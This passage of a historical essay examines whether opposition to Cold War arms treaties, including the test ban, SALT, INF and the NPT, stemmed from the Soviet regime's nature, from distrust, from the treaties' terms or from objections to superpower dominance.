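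Senators also worried about recognition, mainly because of East Germany. In his message sending them the treaty, Kennedy assured them, among other things, that it would not "alter the status of unrecognized regimes". Bechhoefer thinks Kennedy felt he needed such assurances to win the vote. Senator Barry Goldwater wanted to delay the treaty until the Soviet Union had withdrawn its forces from Cuba. Speakers constantly brought up communism in the debate, but usually as a reason to expect bad faith, and they could point to September 1961, when Moscow had abruptly ended an informal pause in testing.

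Nineteen senators voted against the treaty, including eleven Democrats, mostly from the South. In August a Gallup poll found roughly 63 per cent of the public in favour of ratification and 17 per cent against, and by September the pollster Louis Harris put approval at about 80 per cent. The pollsters asked whether people approved of the treaty, so we can't tell from these figures how many opponents minded who had written it. But even if everyone who opposed it in Gallup's poll did so because the Soviet Union was a dictatorship, that would be about one American in six.

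### SALT I and the argument over numbers

Nixon's staff expected the 1972 agreements to be criticised for their terms. The *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), which Henry Kissinger's office prepared for the Moscow summit, open with the criticisms the office thought most likely. The first is that the ABM Treaty would leave the United States with a "worthless" defence of its missile sites and do nothing about the Soviet missiles aimed at them.

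The most important critic was Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator from Washington State. The interim agreement allowed the Soviet Union 1,618 land-based long-range missiles and the United States 1,054, and it also gave the Soviets a higher limit on submarine missiles. Supporters replied that the Americans had more bombers and could put more warheads on each missile. Jackson proposed an amendment asking the President to seek a future treaty that did not hold the United States to lower limits than the Soviet Union, and the Senate adopted it by 56 votes to 35. The Senate had already approved the ABM Treaty by 88 to 2. James Buckley of New York, one of the two senators who voted against the treaty, doubted that it was prudent or moral for a country to give up the right to defend its civilians.

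Jackson distrusted the Soviet government as much as anyone in the Senate, but in his amendment he asked for another treaty with it, with limits more favorable to the United States. In 1974 President Ford and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, agreed at Vladivostok that the next treaty should set equal totals for both countries. According to a State Department history in the Reagan Library, this met the demands of Congress and the Defense Department.

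Brezhnev signed the 1972 agreements as General Secretary of the Communist Party, though he was neither head of state nor head of government. The State Department's *259. Memorandum of Conversation*, which records the summit's first full session, lists him only by his party title, alongside the two men who held those offices: Nikolai Podgorny, chairman of the Presidium of the Supreme Soviet, and Aleksei Kosygin, chairman of the Council of Ministers. Nixon suggested that the General Secretary designate suitable people to sign the various documents, and said he was keen to sign some himself. He evidently assumed that the party leader could decide who signed for the Soviet state. In 1988 Helms called another treaty invalid over a signature of this kind, but only two senators voted against the ABM Treaty.

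### SALT II and the Committee on the Present Danger

SALT II met much stronger opposition. Brezhnev had become chairman of the Presidium in 1977, so he did hold a state office when he and President Carter signed the treaty in June 1979, but this made no difference to its critics. They objected that the treaty let the Soviet Union keep about 300 very large missiles of a kind the United States did not have, and that it left out a Soviet bomber called the Backfire. They also doubted that the United States could check compliance, because the revolution in Iran had just shut down two American listening posts that monitored Soviet missile tests.

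The best-organised opponents belonged to the Committee on the Present Danger, a group of former officials and academics formed in 1976. In its pamphlets, the committee traced Moscow's foreign policy to communist ideology and an unaccountable ruling elite, and concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking military superiority and would use it. This was a trust objection, because the committee used the nature of the regime to predict its conduct. Paul Nitze, a committee leader who had helped to negotiate SALT I, spent most of his own testimony on missile sizes and warhead numbers.

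A dispute over procedure shows that these critics assumed Soviet consent could be binding. In 1979 the staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee advised that if the Senate attached reservations to SALT II, Soviet silence would count as agreement. According to the Heritage Foundation, a group of Yale professors disagreed, including Robert Bork and Eugene Rostow, a founder of the Committee on the Present Danger. They wanted the Senate to require the Soviet Union's explicit consent to any change in either side's obligations, and the Foreign Relations Committee took their advice. Rostow, one of the treaty's fiercest opponents, worried that the Soviet government might later deny having agreed to something, which would matter only if its agreement could bind it.

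Jackson is a harder case. SALT II gave him the equal totals he had asked for, but he still opposed it and compared the policy behind it to the appeasement of the 1930s. He may have had a deeper reason all along, probably a conviction that Moscow would exploit any agreement it signed. He held that view openly, and someone could share it without objecting to a communist state helping to write a treaty.

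The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved SALT II by only 9 votes to 6. On 3 January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to delay its debate on the treaty, and the Senate never took it up again. Each government still said it would observe the treaty's limits as long as the other did. President Reagan, who had campaigned against SALT II, said in May 1982 that he would do nothing to undercut the SALT agreements while the Soviet Union showed equal restraint, according to a history published by The Aerospace Corporation (2021). He kept to that policy until 1986.

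### Should arms control wait for human rights?

Jackson also led the campaign to penalize the Soviet government for how it treated its own citizens. The Jackson–Vanik amendment, which became law in January 1975, denied normal trade terms to communist countries that restricted emigration. It did not cover arms control, but some critics of détente, the policy of easing tension with Moscow, wanted arms agreements to depend on human rights too.

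Supporters of this kind of linkage argued that Moscow wanted the agreements and might make concessions to get them. They also argued that a government that jails people for reporting what it does can hide treaty violations too. Kissinger and later Carter's officials argued against it, saying that limits on Soviet missiles protected Americans, so withholding them to punish Moscow would also punish the United States. Carter wrote a personal letter to the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov in February 1977 and kept negotiating SALT II with the government that was harassing Sakharov.

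Soviet dissidents had more right than any senator to say that the government in Moscow did not represent its people. Sakharov came close to saying this in August 1973, when he told foreign journalists that détente without democratisation would be dangerous because the West would be strengthening a closed country that could hide what it was doing. The following month he wrote to Congress in support of Jackson's trade amendment. But he never thought that arms treaties should wait for democracy. In 1980 he wrote from internal exile that war, peace and disarmament deserved absolute priority even in the most difficult circumstances. In February 1987, newly released, he urged the Soviet government to stop making missile cuts conditional on limits to American missile defence. The Politburo dropped that condition for medium-range missiles later that month, which opened the way to the INF Treaty.

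Alexander Solzhenitsyn, the novelist Moscow expelled in 1974, was far more hostile to dealing with the Soviet government. In a June 1975 speech to American trade unionists, he complained that Washington had recognised it at all in 1933. He said real détente required Soviet actions to be subject to a free press, public opinion and a freely elected parliament. Until they were, he said, there was no guarantee that Moscow would keep an agreement.

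Solzhenitsyn wanted the Soviet Union to have representative government, which would satisfy an objection to the regime itself. His reason was that elections and newspapers would stop Soviet leaders from breaking their word overnight, so he was treating democracy as a method of verification. Inspectors who could do the same job would have answered that part of his complaint, but not his objection that the United States had treated a criminal government as a respectable one in 1933.

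### Helms's point of order

By the time the INF Treaty reached the Senate floor in May 1988, its opponents knew they would probably lose. Time had reported during the hearings that no more than a dozen senators opposed it. Helms first attacked Gorbachev's signature.

Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987 as General Secretary of the Communist Party, the same title Brezhnev had used in 1972. Andrei Gromyko was chairman of the Presidium, and Nikolai Ryzhkov headed the government. Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, was also in Washington, and his office would have let him sign without "full powers". Helms argued that the treaty before the Senate was invalid because Gorbachev had signed it instead.

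In a democracy, the most powerful person nearly always holds an office with legal authority to sign treaties. The 1977 Soviet constitution called the Communist Party the leading and guiding force of society, and the party's general secretary ran the country whether or not he also held a state post. The White House was open about Gorbachev's title. Eleven days before the point of order, Reagan (1988), in *Radio Address to the Nation on the Soviet-United States Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces*, told listeners that he and "Soviet General Secretary Gorbachev" had signed the treaty. Gorbachev became chairman of the Presidium that October, and if he had done so a year earlier, Helms would have had no basis for his objection.

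This objection has a good legal reply, since states may dispense with full powers when their practice shows that they regard someone as their representative. A general secretary had signed the ABM Treaty, which had by then been in force for more than fifteen years. Helms entered the Senate in January 1973, too late to vote on that treaty. The parties to the INF Treaty were also states, and the text in the American Presidency Project's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* (1987) opens by naming the United States and the Soviet Union as "the Parties".

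A defective signature would not have mattered for long, because signing did not bring the treaty into force. Both states still had to ratify it, and under article 8 of the Vienna Convention a state can confirm an act by someone who lacked authority to perform it. As the Heritage Foundation had explained to senators in January, the other government first tells the State Department that it has completed its own procedures, such as approval by the Supreme Soviet, and then the two sides exchange their ratifications. Helms could fairly say on 18 May that no Soviet state body had yet approved the treaty. The Presidium approved it on 28 May, before the United States became bound by it, and Reagan and Gorbachev exchanged the documents in Moscow on 1 June.

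Claiborne Pell, the Democratic chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, made the motion that disposed of the point of order, according to Voteview. Only six senators sided with Helms against the motion.

Helms's objection was mostly technical, since a state official's signature would have met it. Taken at face value, it respected the Soviet constitution, which Soviet leaders themselves often disregarded. He could have gone on to argue that the party had captured the state, so nobody in Moscow could speak for the Soviet people. That would have been an objection to the regime, and no change of signatory could have met it.

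### Warheads, cheating and the final vote

Helms put more effort into his other objections. He complained that the treaty destroyed missiles but let both sides keep the warheads, which the Soviets might fit to other missiles aimed at the United States. Time described him as willing to try any tactic to slow the treaty down, "including sounding like a liberal". Officials answered that the United States itself had insisted on keeping the warheads, to guard against a shortage of nuclear material and to keep Soviet inspectors away from sensitive designs.

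Helms mainly accused the Soviets of cheating. On the opening day of the hearings in January, he produced a top-secret document, and senators called the CIA's director, William Webster, to testify about it behind closed doors (Los Angeles Times, *Secret Paper Fuels Debate on Arms Pact*). Helms said that the Soviets had misled Washington about how many missiles they had. Webster confirmed in a letter that Helms's information was substantively accurate, but warned that it was not enough alone to judge whether the United States could monitor the treaty (Papers Past, *Ratifications of I.N.F. pact begin*). Helms also revived a claim that the Soviets could have hidden banned missiles in Cuba. When he accused the administration of giving the public a different picture from its secret testimony, several members of the committee, including Pell, took the administration's side (Los Angeles Times, *Shultz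 Defends U.S. Testimony on Missile Pact*).

The table compares the point of order with other proposals from the same debate. "For" counts senators who supported a proposal or voted against setting it aside. The last row comes from the Los Angeles Times' *Conservatives Rebuffed in Senate as Bid to Amend INF Treaty Text Fails*. The other rows come from Voteview's roll calls, including *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 570* on SALT II and *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 571* on NATO supplies.

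| Proposal | Kind of objection | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare the treaty invalid because no Soviet government official signed it | Mostly technical | 6 | 91 |
| Wait until the President certifies that Soviet reports on SS-20 missiles are accurate | Trust | 13 | 81 |
| Wait until he certifies that Moscow is obeying the bans on biological and chemical warfare | Trust | 11 | 86 |
| Wait until he certifies that Moscow is obeying the 1963 test ban | Trust | 10 | 87 |
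| Allow either side to withdraw if the other gives false information | Trust | 9 | 89 |
| Wait until he certifies that Moscow is obeying SALT II | Trust | 8 | 89 |
| Wait until he certifies that NATO has supplies for fifteen days of conventional defence | Terms | 8 | 73 |
| Leave cruise missiles with ordinary explosives out of the treaty | Terms | 28 | 69 |

The proposal with the most support concerned the treaty's terms. Ernest Hollings, a Democrat from South Carolina, argued that giving up conventionally armed cruise missiles would add to the Soviet alliance's advantage in conventional forces. The gap between 6 votes and 13 is too small to show much, especially since some senators may have shared the complaint but thought a point of order was the wrong way to raise it. Still, nothing in these figures suggests that a bloc of senators privately objected to the Soviet government's lack of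 a mandate and was waiting for a chance to say so.

One amendment did bring human rights into the debate. Larry Pressler, a Republican from South Dakota, wanted the President to certify whether the Soviet Union was complying with the 1975 Helsinki agreement, in which Moscow had promised to respect basic freedoms. The Senate rejected the amendment but required the President to raise human rights concerns with the Soviets, according to the Los Angeles Times. A large majority was therefore willing to approve a treaty with the Soviet government in the same resolution that condemned how it treated its people.

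The final vote on 27 May was 93 to 5 (Voteview's *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 586*). Helms and Hollings voted no, as did the Republicans Gordon Humphrey, Steve Symms and Malcolm Wallop. Even supporters had expected about ten opponents. Some senators with doubts presumably voted yes because rejection looked worse. Jeane Kirkpatrick, Reagan's former ambassador to the UN and a prominent conservative, had made that case in January. She disliked parts of the treaty but thought abandoning it would deepen European fears that the United States had become ungovernable. Polls found large majorities in favour, though many respondents expected the Soviets to cheat.

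### What inspectors changed

The Soviet refusal to admit inspectors was the best evidence for the trust objection from 1963 until 1987, when the refusal ended. According to the National Security Archive, the United States proposed inspections at "any time and place" in March 1987, and the Soviets surprised the Americans by accepting. Moscow then offered to go further than Washington wanted. Jack Matlock, the American ambassador, saw this as a symbol of new trust between the two countries.

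Maynard Glitman, the chief American negotiator in Geneva, did not believe the Soviets were prepared to carry out some of their boldest offers, which he thought they made for propaganda. He said this in an oral history published by ADST, an association that records diplomats' recollections. The Americans also had second thoughts about their own proposal, because the Soviets would get the same rights to inspect American factories as the Americans got to inspect Soviet ones. A White House official called this the "Fruit Loops problem" because, under one version of the proposal, Soviet inspectors could have demanded to search a breakfast cereal plant.

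The final system was narrower than "any time and place", but nothing like it had existed before. It worked like this:

1. Each side gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and bases, with photographs and diagrams.
2. Inspectors visited the listed sites to check the figures, and watched the missiles being destroyed.
3. For the first three years, each side could make up to twenty inspections a year at short notice.
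4. American inspectors lived outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, near the Urals, and Soviet inspectors outside one in Utah.

Votkinsk mattered because it assembled the SS-25, which the treaty allowed and which looked very much like the banned SS-20. The Americans won the right to open a few of the sealed canisters each year. They also wrote into the treaty an X-ray machine that engineers still had to build. Under the treaty the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

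Opponents of the INF Treaty still distrusted the Soviets, but their objections became more specific. They could no longer say that the Soviets would refuse inspections, so they questioned whether the initial list of missiles was complete and whether others might be hidden where inspectors could not go. An objection to the communist regime itself would remain even if inspection were perfect. No treaty has offered perfect inspection, but the INF Treaty came closer than any before it, and only five senators voted against it, even though the Soviet Union was still a one-party state. Other things had changed besides inspection. The terms required much deeper Soviet cuts, Gorbachev had begun to relax censorship, and a Republican president with a long record of anti-communism was asking the Senate to approve the treaty.

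Accusations of cheating eventually ended the INF Treaty. Its inspection rights expired in 2001, after thirteen years. The United States later accused Russia of testing and deploying a banned cruise missile. Russia denied this, and the United States withdrew in 2019. The end of Soviet one-party rule almost thirty years earlier had not prevented this. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, and that treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor in place. The 1963 test ban is still in force.

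### Condemning a government and signing with it

In March 1983 Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire", but he said in the same speech that the United States should not refuse to seek an understanding with it. He could hold both views because he thought of a treaty as a bargain between countries. "Treaties are agreements between sovereign states," he told the Senate in a June 1988 message (Reagan Library, 1988). He was arguing about how to interpret the INF Treaty, but the principle also explains why he could sign it. Each side in a bargain needs the other to be able to deliver what it promises, but doesn't need to admire it. Reagan's favourite proverb, "trust, but verify", reflected his own lack of admiration for the Soviet Union.

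Some of Reagan's old allies thought he had given away too much. Howard Phillips, a conservative organiser, called him a "useful idiot" for Soviet propaganda, and newspaper advertisements compared him to Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister who signed the Munich agreement with Hitler. Their serious argument, which Solzhenitsyn had made better, was that a treaty gives a dictatorship standing it has not earned. When an American president and a Soviet leader sign the same page, viewers see two equals. Soviet television could show the scene to people who had never had a chance to vote their government out, as proof that the world accepted it, and dissidents could conclude that nobody abroad was on their side.

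The record of the 1972 summit gives this argument some support. Nixon told the Soviet leaders that the two peoples would have to deal with each other "on an equal basis", and that he respected people who believed as strongly in their system as he did in his. Brezhnev and his colleagues highly valued such language. It also strengthens Helms's point of order, because by accepting a party leader's signature, the United States was arguably accepting the party's claim to own the state.

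The usual reply is that Moscow's standing came from its weapons. Nixon made the same point in that meeting when he contrasted the Soviet Union with Bolivia, whose leaders were on good terms with Washington but whose agreements would make little difference to the world. The United States had recognised the Soviet government thirty years before the test ban, and refusing to sign would have left that government in power with more missiles. Agreements could also help the government's critics. After Moscow published the Helsinki agreement in 1975, Soviet dissidents set up a group to report the government's violations, though many of them went to prison for it.

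The reply does not fully answer the argument, because a ceremony may help a dictatorship a little even if its power comes from elsewhere. But a government can weigh the unearned standing that signing gives the other side against the number of missiles destroyed. Someone who thinks this drawback is too great can still regard the treaty as binding once both states have ratified it. The argument, like the regime objection, would not apply if Moscow had a representative government, but it does not claim that a treaty with an unrepresentative government lacks authority.

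A president can also reduce objections to a treaty with a communist state by pressing that state on human rights at the same time. Reagan's briefing book for Moscow, *Moscow Summit* (Reagan Library, 1988), put prisoners of conscience and religious rights on the same agenda as the INF Treaty. On 30 May 1988, two days before he and Gorbachev exchanged the ratifications, Reagan invited dozens of dissidents and refuseniks (Soviet Jews whom the government would not allow to emigrate) to the American ambassador's house. He told them that he had come to give them strength.

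## Did other countries reject the Non-Proliferation Treaty because Washington and Moscow wrote it?

Americans who argued over SALT and the INF Treaty were judging their own government's agreements. With the NPT, most countries were judging a treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union had written together, and its main duty, to do without nuclear weapons, fell on states that did not yet have any. Several governments objected that two nuclear powers were making rules for everyone else, and they blamed Washington at least as much as Moscow. Only China and its ally Albania made much of the Soviet Union's form of government, and they complained that it was no longer properly communist.

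### How the two governments came to write one text

In 1961 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed between themselves to set up the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva, according to an internal U.S. State Department history. They chaired it jointly, so the two countries that wrote the treaty also ran the meetings where other states could try to change it. Five members belonged to NATO, five to the Warsaw Pact and eight to neither, though France left its seat empty. UN staff served the committee, but it was not a UN body, according to *NPT@50*, a study from the Indian defence research institute IDSA.

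Each superpower first proposed its own draft, the Americans on 17 August 1965 and the Soviets on 24 September, according to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee's *Draft of the Report of the Committee of 18 Nations* (1968). They disagreed mainly about West Germany. Washington wanted to keep open a plan for a NATO nuclear fleet in which West Germans would serve, and Moscow wanted a treaty that ruled it out. After the Americans dropped the plan in late 1966, the committee's American and Soviet co-chairmen could write common articles, and they presented a shared text on 24 August 1967. In *Statement by the President on the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee's Draft Treaty*, President Johnson (1967) tried to answer the likely complaint in advance, saying that the issue was no longer "whether some have nuclear weapons while others do not", but whether nations would stop a bad situation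 from getting worse.

The August text left the article on inspection blank. Euratom, the nuclear agency of six Western European countries allied with the United States, already inspected civilian plants in those countries. The five members without nuclear weapons did not want the IAEA to replace it. Soviet officials thought that Euratom members would in effect be inspecting themselves. When Moscow offered a compromise in September, Wilhelm Grewe, the West German ambassador to NATO, called it discriminatory, and the Italian ambassador agreed. According to the U.S. Department of State, both also had complaints about the American version but disliked the Soviet one more. In January 1968 the Soviet Union accepted American wording that let a group of states negotiate with the IAEA together. The Americans added an assurance that the IAEA could still confirm that nobody was diverting material to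 weapons. On 18 January the co-chairmen submitted separate but identical texts.

### What other states managed to change

By then the co-chairmen had accepted several amendments, most of them from Mexico, and they accepted more before the treaty opened for signature.

| Subject | Who pressed for it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful nuclear energy (article IV) | Mexico | Parties promise to share information and, after a change on 31 May 1968, equipment and materials |
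| Peaceful explosions, for example to dig canals (V) | Mexico | Nuclear powers offer the benefits to other states, which may not build such devices themselves |
| Disarmament (VI) | Mexico | Every party promises to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, with no deadline |
| Nuclear-free regions (VII) | Mexico | States may agree to keep nuclear weapons out of their region |
| Reviews (VIII) | Britain, with wide support | Review conferences also consider the aims in the preamble |
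| Duration (X) | Italy, among others | After 25 years, a majority of parties decides how long the treaty will last |

Moscow wrote the treaty's sentence on duration. The American draft would have given each party an explicit right to leave after a conference held 25 years into the treaty. The Soviet version cut that right and let a majority decide how long the treaty would continue. Adrian Fisher, an American negotiator, objected, but the Soviet sentence went into the treaty unchanged.

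The co-chairmen also used their control of procedure to prevent an early debate in the UN General Assembly, leaving other members' papers out of the committee's report for 1967 despite Indian and Brazilian protests. American delegates described the mood in Geneva as "great frustration and irritation". The committee never endorsed the treaty. It could not do so without unanimity, the Soviet co-chairman says in the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State*. The superpowers instead sent their joint draft of 11 March 1968 to the General Assembly with a report on the discussion.

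*The treaty on the non-proliferation of nuclear weapons* (1968), a diplomatic note by the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the debate in the UN General Assembly. Italy, in NATO, and Romania, in the Warsaw Pact, were the only members of the two alliances still pressing hard for changes. The most stubborn resistance came from African states angry at how the great powers had handled South West Africa (now Namibia), which South Africa ruled. The French thought the concessions of 31 May were "more apparent than real", but useful to delegations that wanted an excuse to give way to American and Soviet pressure. On 12 June the Assembly endorsed the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions.

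### What the critics said

The table gives one statement from each of the main critics.

| Country | Statement | Kind of objection | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Its delegate in Geneva called the American offer of peaceful explosions "atomic apartheid" | Power | Never |
| Brazil | Its delegate called the draft "one-sided" and "discriminatory" | Power | 1998 |
| West Germany | Franz Josef Strauss, the finance minister, called it a "Versailles of cosmic dimensions" | Power | 1975 |
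| France | Its UN ambassador said that the real issue was nuclear disarmament | Terms | 1992 |
| China | The People's Daily called it a "thoroughly unequal treaty" and its Soviet author a "renegade clique" | Power, with an attack on the Soviet regime | 1992 |
| Albania | Its delegation condemned the very principle of the treaty, as China did | Much the same as China's | 1990 |

India was a democracy and Brazil a military dictatorship, and both complained of discrimination. India's private papers are better evidence than its speeches, because officials writing to one another had no reason to hide a dislike of Soviet authorship. By April 1968 the government had decided not to sign. M. A. Husain, a senior diplomat, listed India's public objections for colleagues but doubted two of them. He thought it hard to justify putting disarmament into a treaty about the spread of weapons, and he called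 the distinction between peaceful and military explosives scientifically untenable. He still advised India to keep complaining about the superpowers' growing arsenals, to "justify our decision not to sign NPT". A committee of senior officials agreed that India should continue to object to unequal inspections, but not to the point of embarrassing the Soviet Union.

Those officials were thinking about China. It had beaten India in a border war in 1962 and tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964, and the treaty would have let China keep its bomb while forbidding India one. Husain advised against emphasizing this in public, partly because it might strengthen Indians who wanted a bomb. IDSA concludes that India used the language of principle to cover a decision about national interest. India's complaint was therefore not purely about unequal power, but this doesn't suggest that India objected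 to the Soviet system of government. Its officials could have complained in private that a one-party state was writing their rules, but they worried about offending Moscow.

West German politicians took the treaty most personally, because it was partly about their country. State Department analysts thought Moscow might at first have wanted it mainly as an extra control on West Germany. In February 1967 Konrad Adenauer, the former chancellor, called it "the Morgenthau Plan squared", after a wartime proposal by the American Treasury Secretary to strip Germany of its heavy industry. Franz Josef Strauss compared it to the Treaty of Versailles, which was dictated mainly by France, Britain and the United States. Kurt Georg Kiesinger, the chancellor, spoke of "atomic complicity" between the superpowers. Adenauer and Strauss both deeply distrusted the Soviet Union, yet elected governments had been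 responsible for both of the precedents they chose. They resented victors imposing a settlement on Germany, which a democratic Russia could also have done.

West Germany's most awkward moment in Geneva concerned the recognition of East Germany. Bonn wanted the committee to circulate its memorandum of March 1968, which asked for firmer promises on disarmament and a ban on nuclear blackmail. The Soviet co-chairman said that East Germany must then have the same right. Bonn agreed for this one occasion, but withdrew its request when it learned that the committee's report would refer to papers from "governments". West Germany signed the treaty in November 1969 under a new chancellor, Willy Brandt. It ratified the treaty in 1975, after the IAEA and Euratom had agreed on inspections, although the Soviet government was no more representative than before.

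France refused to sign but promised to behave "exactly as the States which decide to adhere to it". According to the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs, no delegation criticised it for this. France already had nuclear weapons, so the promise only meant not helping others to get them. Still, a government that thought Soviet authorship made the rule unacceptable would hardly have volunteered to follow it. According to the archive's summary of a 1967 note by Francis Perrin, the head of French atomic research, he saw opposition to the treaty within France as an after-the-fact justification for having built the bomb.

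### China's quarrel with Moscow

China's objection began with the 1963 test ban. By then China and the Soviet Union, both communist, had fallen out, and Beijing accused Moscow of "revisionism", or abandoning revolution to get along with capitalists. On 31 July the Chinese government called the test ban a "dirty fraud" and charged the Soviet Union with allying with imperialism against socialism. According to the CIA's *Survey of Communist Bloc Broadcasts* (1963), the statement also accused Moscow of betraying the interests of the Soviet people. Three days later the People's Daily ran an editorial titled "This Is a Betrayal of the Soviet People". Moscow called the charge "impudent", but Pravda and Izvestiya printed the Chinese statement in full so that readers could see how far Beijing had gone.

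This is close to a regime objection. China was publicly accusing the Soviet government, which had helped write a treaty, of acting against its own people. In Beijing's view, a government represented its people by serving the revolution, and the Soviet leaders had stopped doing so. Elections had no part in this standard, since the Chinese government was unelected too.

Mostly, however, China criticized the leaders because it objected to the treaty's terms. Beijing quoted earlier Soviet speeches arguing that a partial ban would let the Americans go on improving their weapons underground. The People's Daily called that earlier position correct and said that Khrushchev had betrayed his people by dropping it. A different text would have removed much of this complaint, even with the same Soviet leaders in power. China also proposed a treaty under which every country would destroy its nuclear weapons,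 and Premier Zhou Enlai suggested a conference on it in a letter to all the world's heads of government, published in Peking Review (1963). Beijing was therefore inviting Kennedy and Khrushchev to negotiate in the same week that it was denouncing them.

China also wanted to build its own bomb. Before the test ban, it had privately warned Moscow not to take on obligations on China's behalf or give up China's right to make nuclear weapons. When it tested its first bomb, the Chinese Government (1964) again called the test ban a fraud and said every sovereign state had a right to self-defence.

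Beijing attacked the NPT in stronger language but on much the same grounds. The People's Daily commentary, published in English in Peking Review (1968), called the treaty a plot by American imperialists and the Soviet "revisionist renegade clique". Its detailed complaints were about unequal duties, since the two "nuclear overlords" could go on making weapons and had not promised to spare states without them, while everyone else gave up the right to a deterrent. The commentator quoted a proverb about magistrates who may burn down houses while common people may not light lamps. The commentary also made a complaint specific to China, that superpower guarantees to India and China's other neighbours would help to encircle it.

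Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against the treaty. Albania had broken with Moscow in 1961 and sided with China. Tanzania's president, Julius Nyerere, arrived in Beijing on a state visit six days after the vote.

### Why China joined in 1992

China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1992, having denounced the same text in 1968. The text had always suited China better than Beijing admitted, because it counts any state that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 as a nuclear-weapon state, with the right to keep its weapons. China's circumstances had changed since 1968. It had held a permanent seat on the UN Security Council since 1971. After soldiers killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, it wanted to repair its standing abroad. The United States was also pressing it over nuclear exports. In June 1991 France announced that it would join, which threatened to leave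 China as the only one of the five recognised nuclear powers outside the treaty.

The timing suggests that China was not waiting for Moscow to return to orthodox communism before joining. Beijing announced its decision in principle in August 1991, shortly before the attempted coup in Moscow and four months before the Soviet Union dissolved. By then Mikhail Gorbachev had departed from orthodox communism much more than Khrushchev had. Albania also joined while the Soviet Union still existed. But China had itself abandoned most of Mao's economic doctrine by then, so its leaders may have lost interest in the old quarrel without ever deciding that Moscow had a right to write the rules. The evidence fits an objection based on power that faded as China became powerful, and an ideological objection that faded over the same period.

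### The Senate's vote

The US Senate had an obvious opportunity to object to Soviet authorship of the NPT. President Johnson sent it the treaty in July 1968, and in August Soviet forces invaded Czechoslovakia, whose communist leaders had been relaxing censorship. Richard Nixon, then running for president, supported the treaty but wanted to delay the vote. Once in office, he asked the Senate to approve it, and on 13 March 1969 it did, by 83 votes to 15. Soviet troops were still in Czechoslovakia. The delay had been a way to show disapproval of the invasion, but the Senate did not require any change in Moscow before approving the treaty.

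The Senate debate was mainly about American commitments. Senator Sam Ervin, a Democrat from North Carolina, feared that the treaty might oblige the United States to defend countries that had given up nuclear weapons. Other critics doubted the inspections or wanted to keep the freedom to help NATO allies with nuclear defences. The Soviet role in writing the treaty was public, since President Johnson had announced the joint draft, but none of the main reservations that opponents proposed was based on it. A senator may have mentioned it in passing.

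### The power objection since 1995

In May 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely, without a vote, under the sentence that Moscow had written in 1968. People who disliked the result complained about the five nuclear powers rather than about who had written the treaty. *China continues bomb tests in Xinjiang*, an article in the Australian socialist newspaper Green Left, describes the extension as confirming the exclusive right of China, the United States, Britain, France and Russia to keep nuclear weapons. China, which had tested a nuclear weapon four days after the decision, now faced the charge of inequality it had once made against the treaty.

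On 7 July 2017, critics of the Non-Proliferation Treaty adopted one of their own, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for everyone. It passed with 122 votes. None of the nuclear-armed states took part in the negotiations. They included India, which had tested weapons in 1974 and 1998 and was now outside a treaty that others had written. In Permanent Mission of India to the UN's *India's EoVs delivered at the 79th UNGA First Committee*, a set of explanations of its votes, India says that it did not take part in the negotiations and is therefore not bound. Legally, India is not bound because it never joined, but its wording suggests that taking part in the drafting matters too. The Permanent Mission of India to the UN (2025) still asks for disarmament under a "non-discriminatory" framework, close to what India wanted in 1968.

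The NPT's 2026 review conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. The immediate cause was a dispute over Iran. The United States insisted on a passage criticising Iran's nuclear conduct, while Iran rejected that passage and objected to the removal of another condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites, according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The conference president chose not to force a public confrontation, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

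The older complaint that the nuclear powers have not disarmed came up again at the 2026 review conference. Later drafts of the outcome document dropped a line saying that the treaty's indefinite extension does not mean indefinite possession of nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) blames all five nuclear powers for the lack of new steps on disarmament. Iran accused the United States, Britain, France and the allies under their protection of breaking their promise to disarm, but did not accuse Russia or China. China's delegate called the treaty a "cornerstone", while the European Union's delegate complained of China's "opaque" nuclear build-up.

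### Moscow as depositary

The Soviet Union's role as a depositary caused little trouble. The superpowers named the three depositary governments in the draft only on 31 May 1968, after a month of debate at the UN. The French Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists this among the day's changes and mentions no protest. Although West Germany was suspicious of the treaty, it signed in Moscow as well as in Washington and London.

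Later complaints about the treaty's depositaries were mainly about Washington. In 1995 the United States, Britain and Russia sponsored a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, which helped win Arab support for extending the treaty. In 2010 the parties asked the same three governments and the UN Secretary-General to call a conference on the subject by 2012. The conference did not take place, and Arab governments chiefly blamed the United States, which had announced the postponement.

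Russia has since given other states a much better reason to object. In 1994 the three depositary governments promised to respect Ukraine's borders as it joined the NPT without nuclear weapons, and Russia broke that promise in 2014 and again in 2022. Ukraine and its supporters have condemned this as damaging to the treaty, and at the 2026 conference the European Union accused Moscow of making nuclear threats and seizing a Ukrainian nuclear power station. The United Nations account of the closing session records no delegate asking Russia to give up its role as a depositary. Delegates may have seen no point in asking, because the role is written into article IX and the treaty cannot be amended without Russia's consent.

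## Did Soviet cheating discredit the Biological Weapons Convention?

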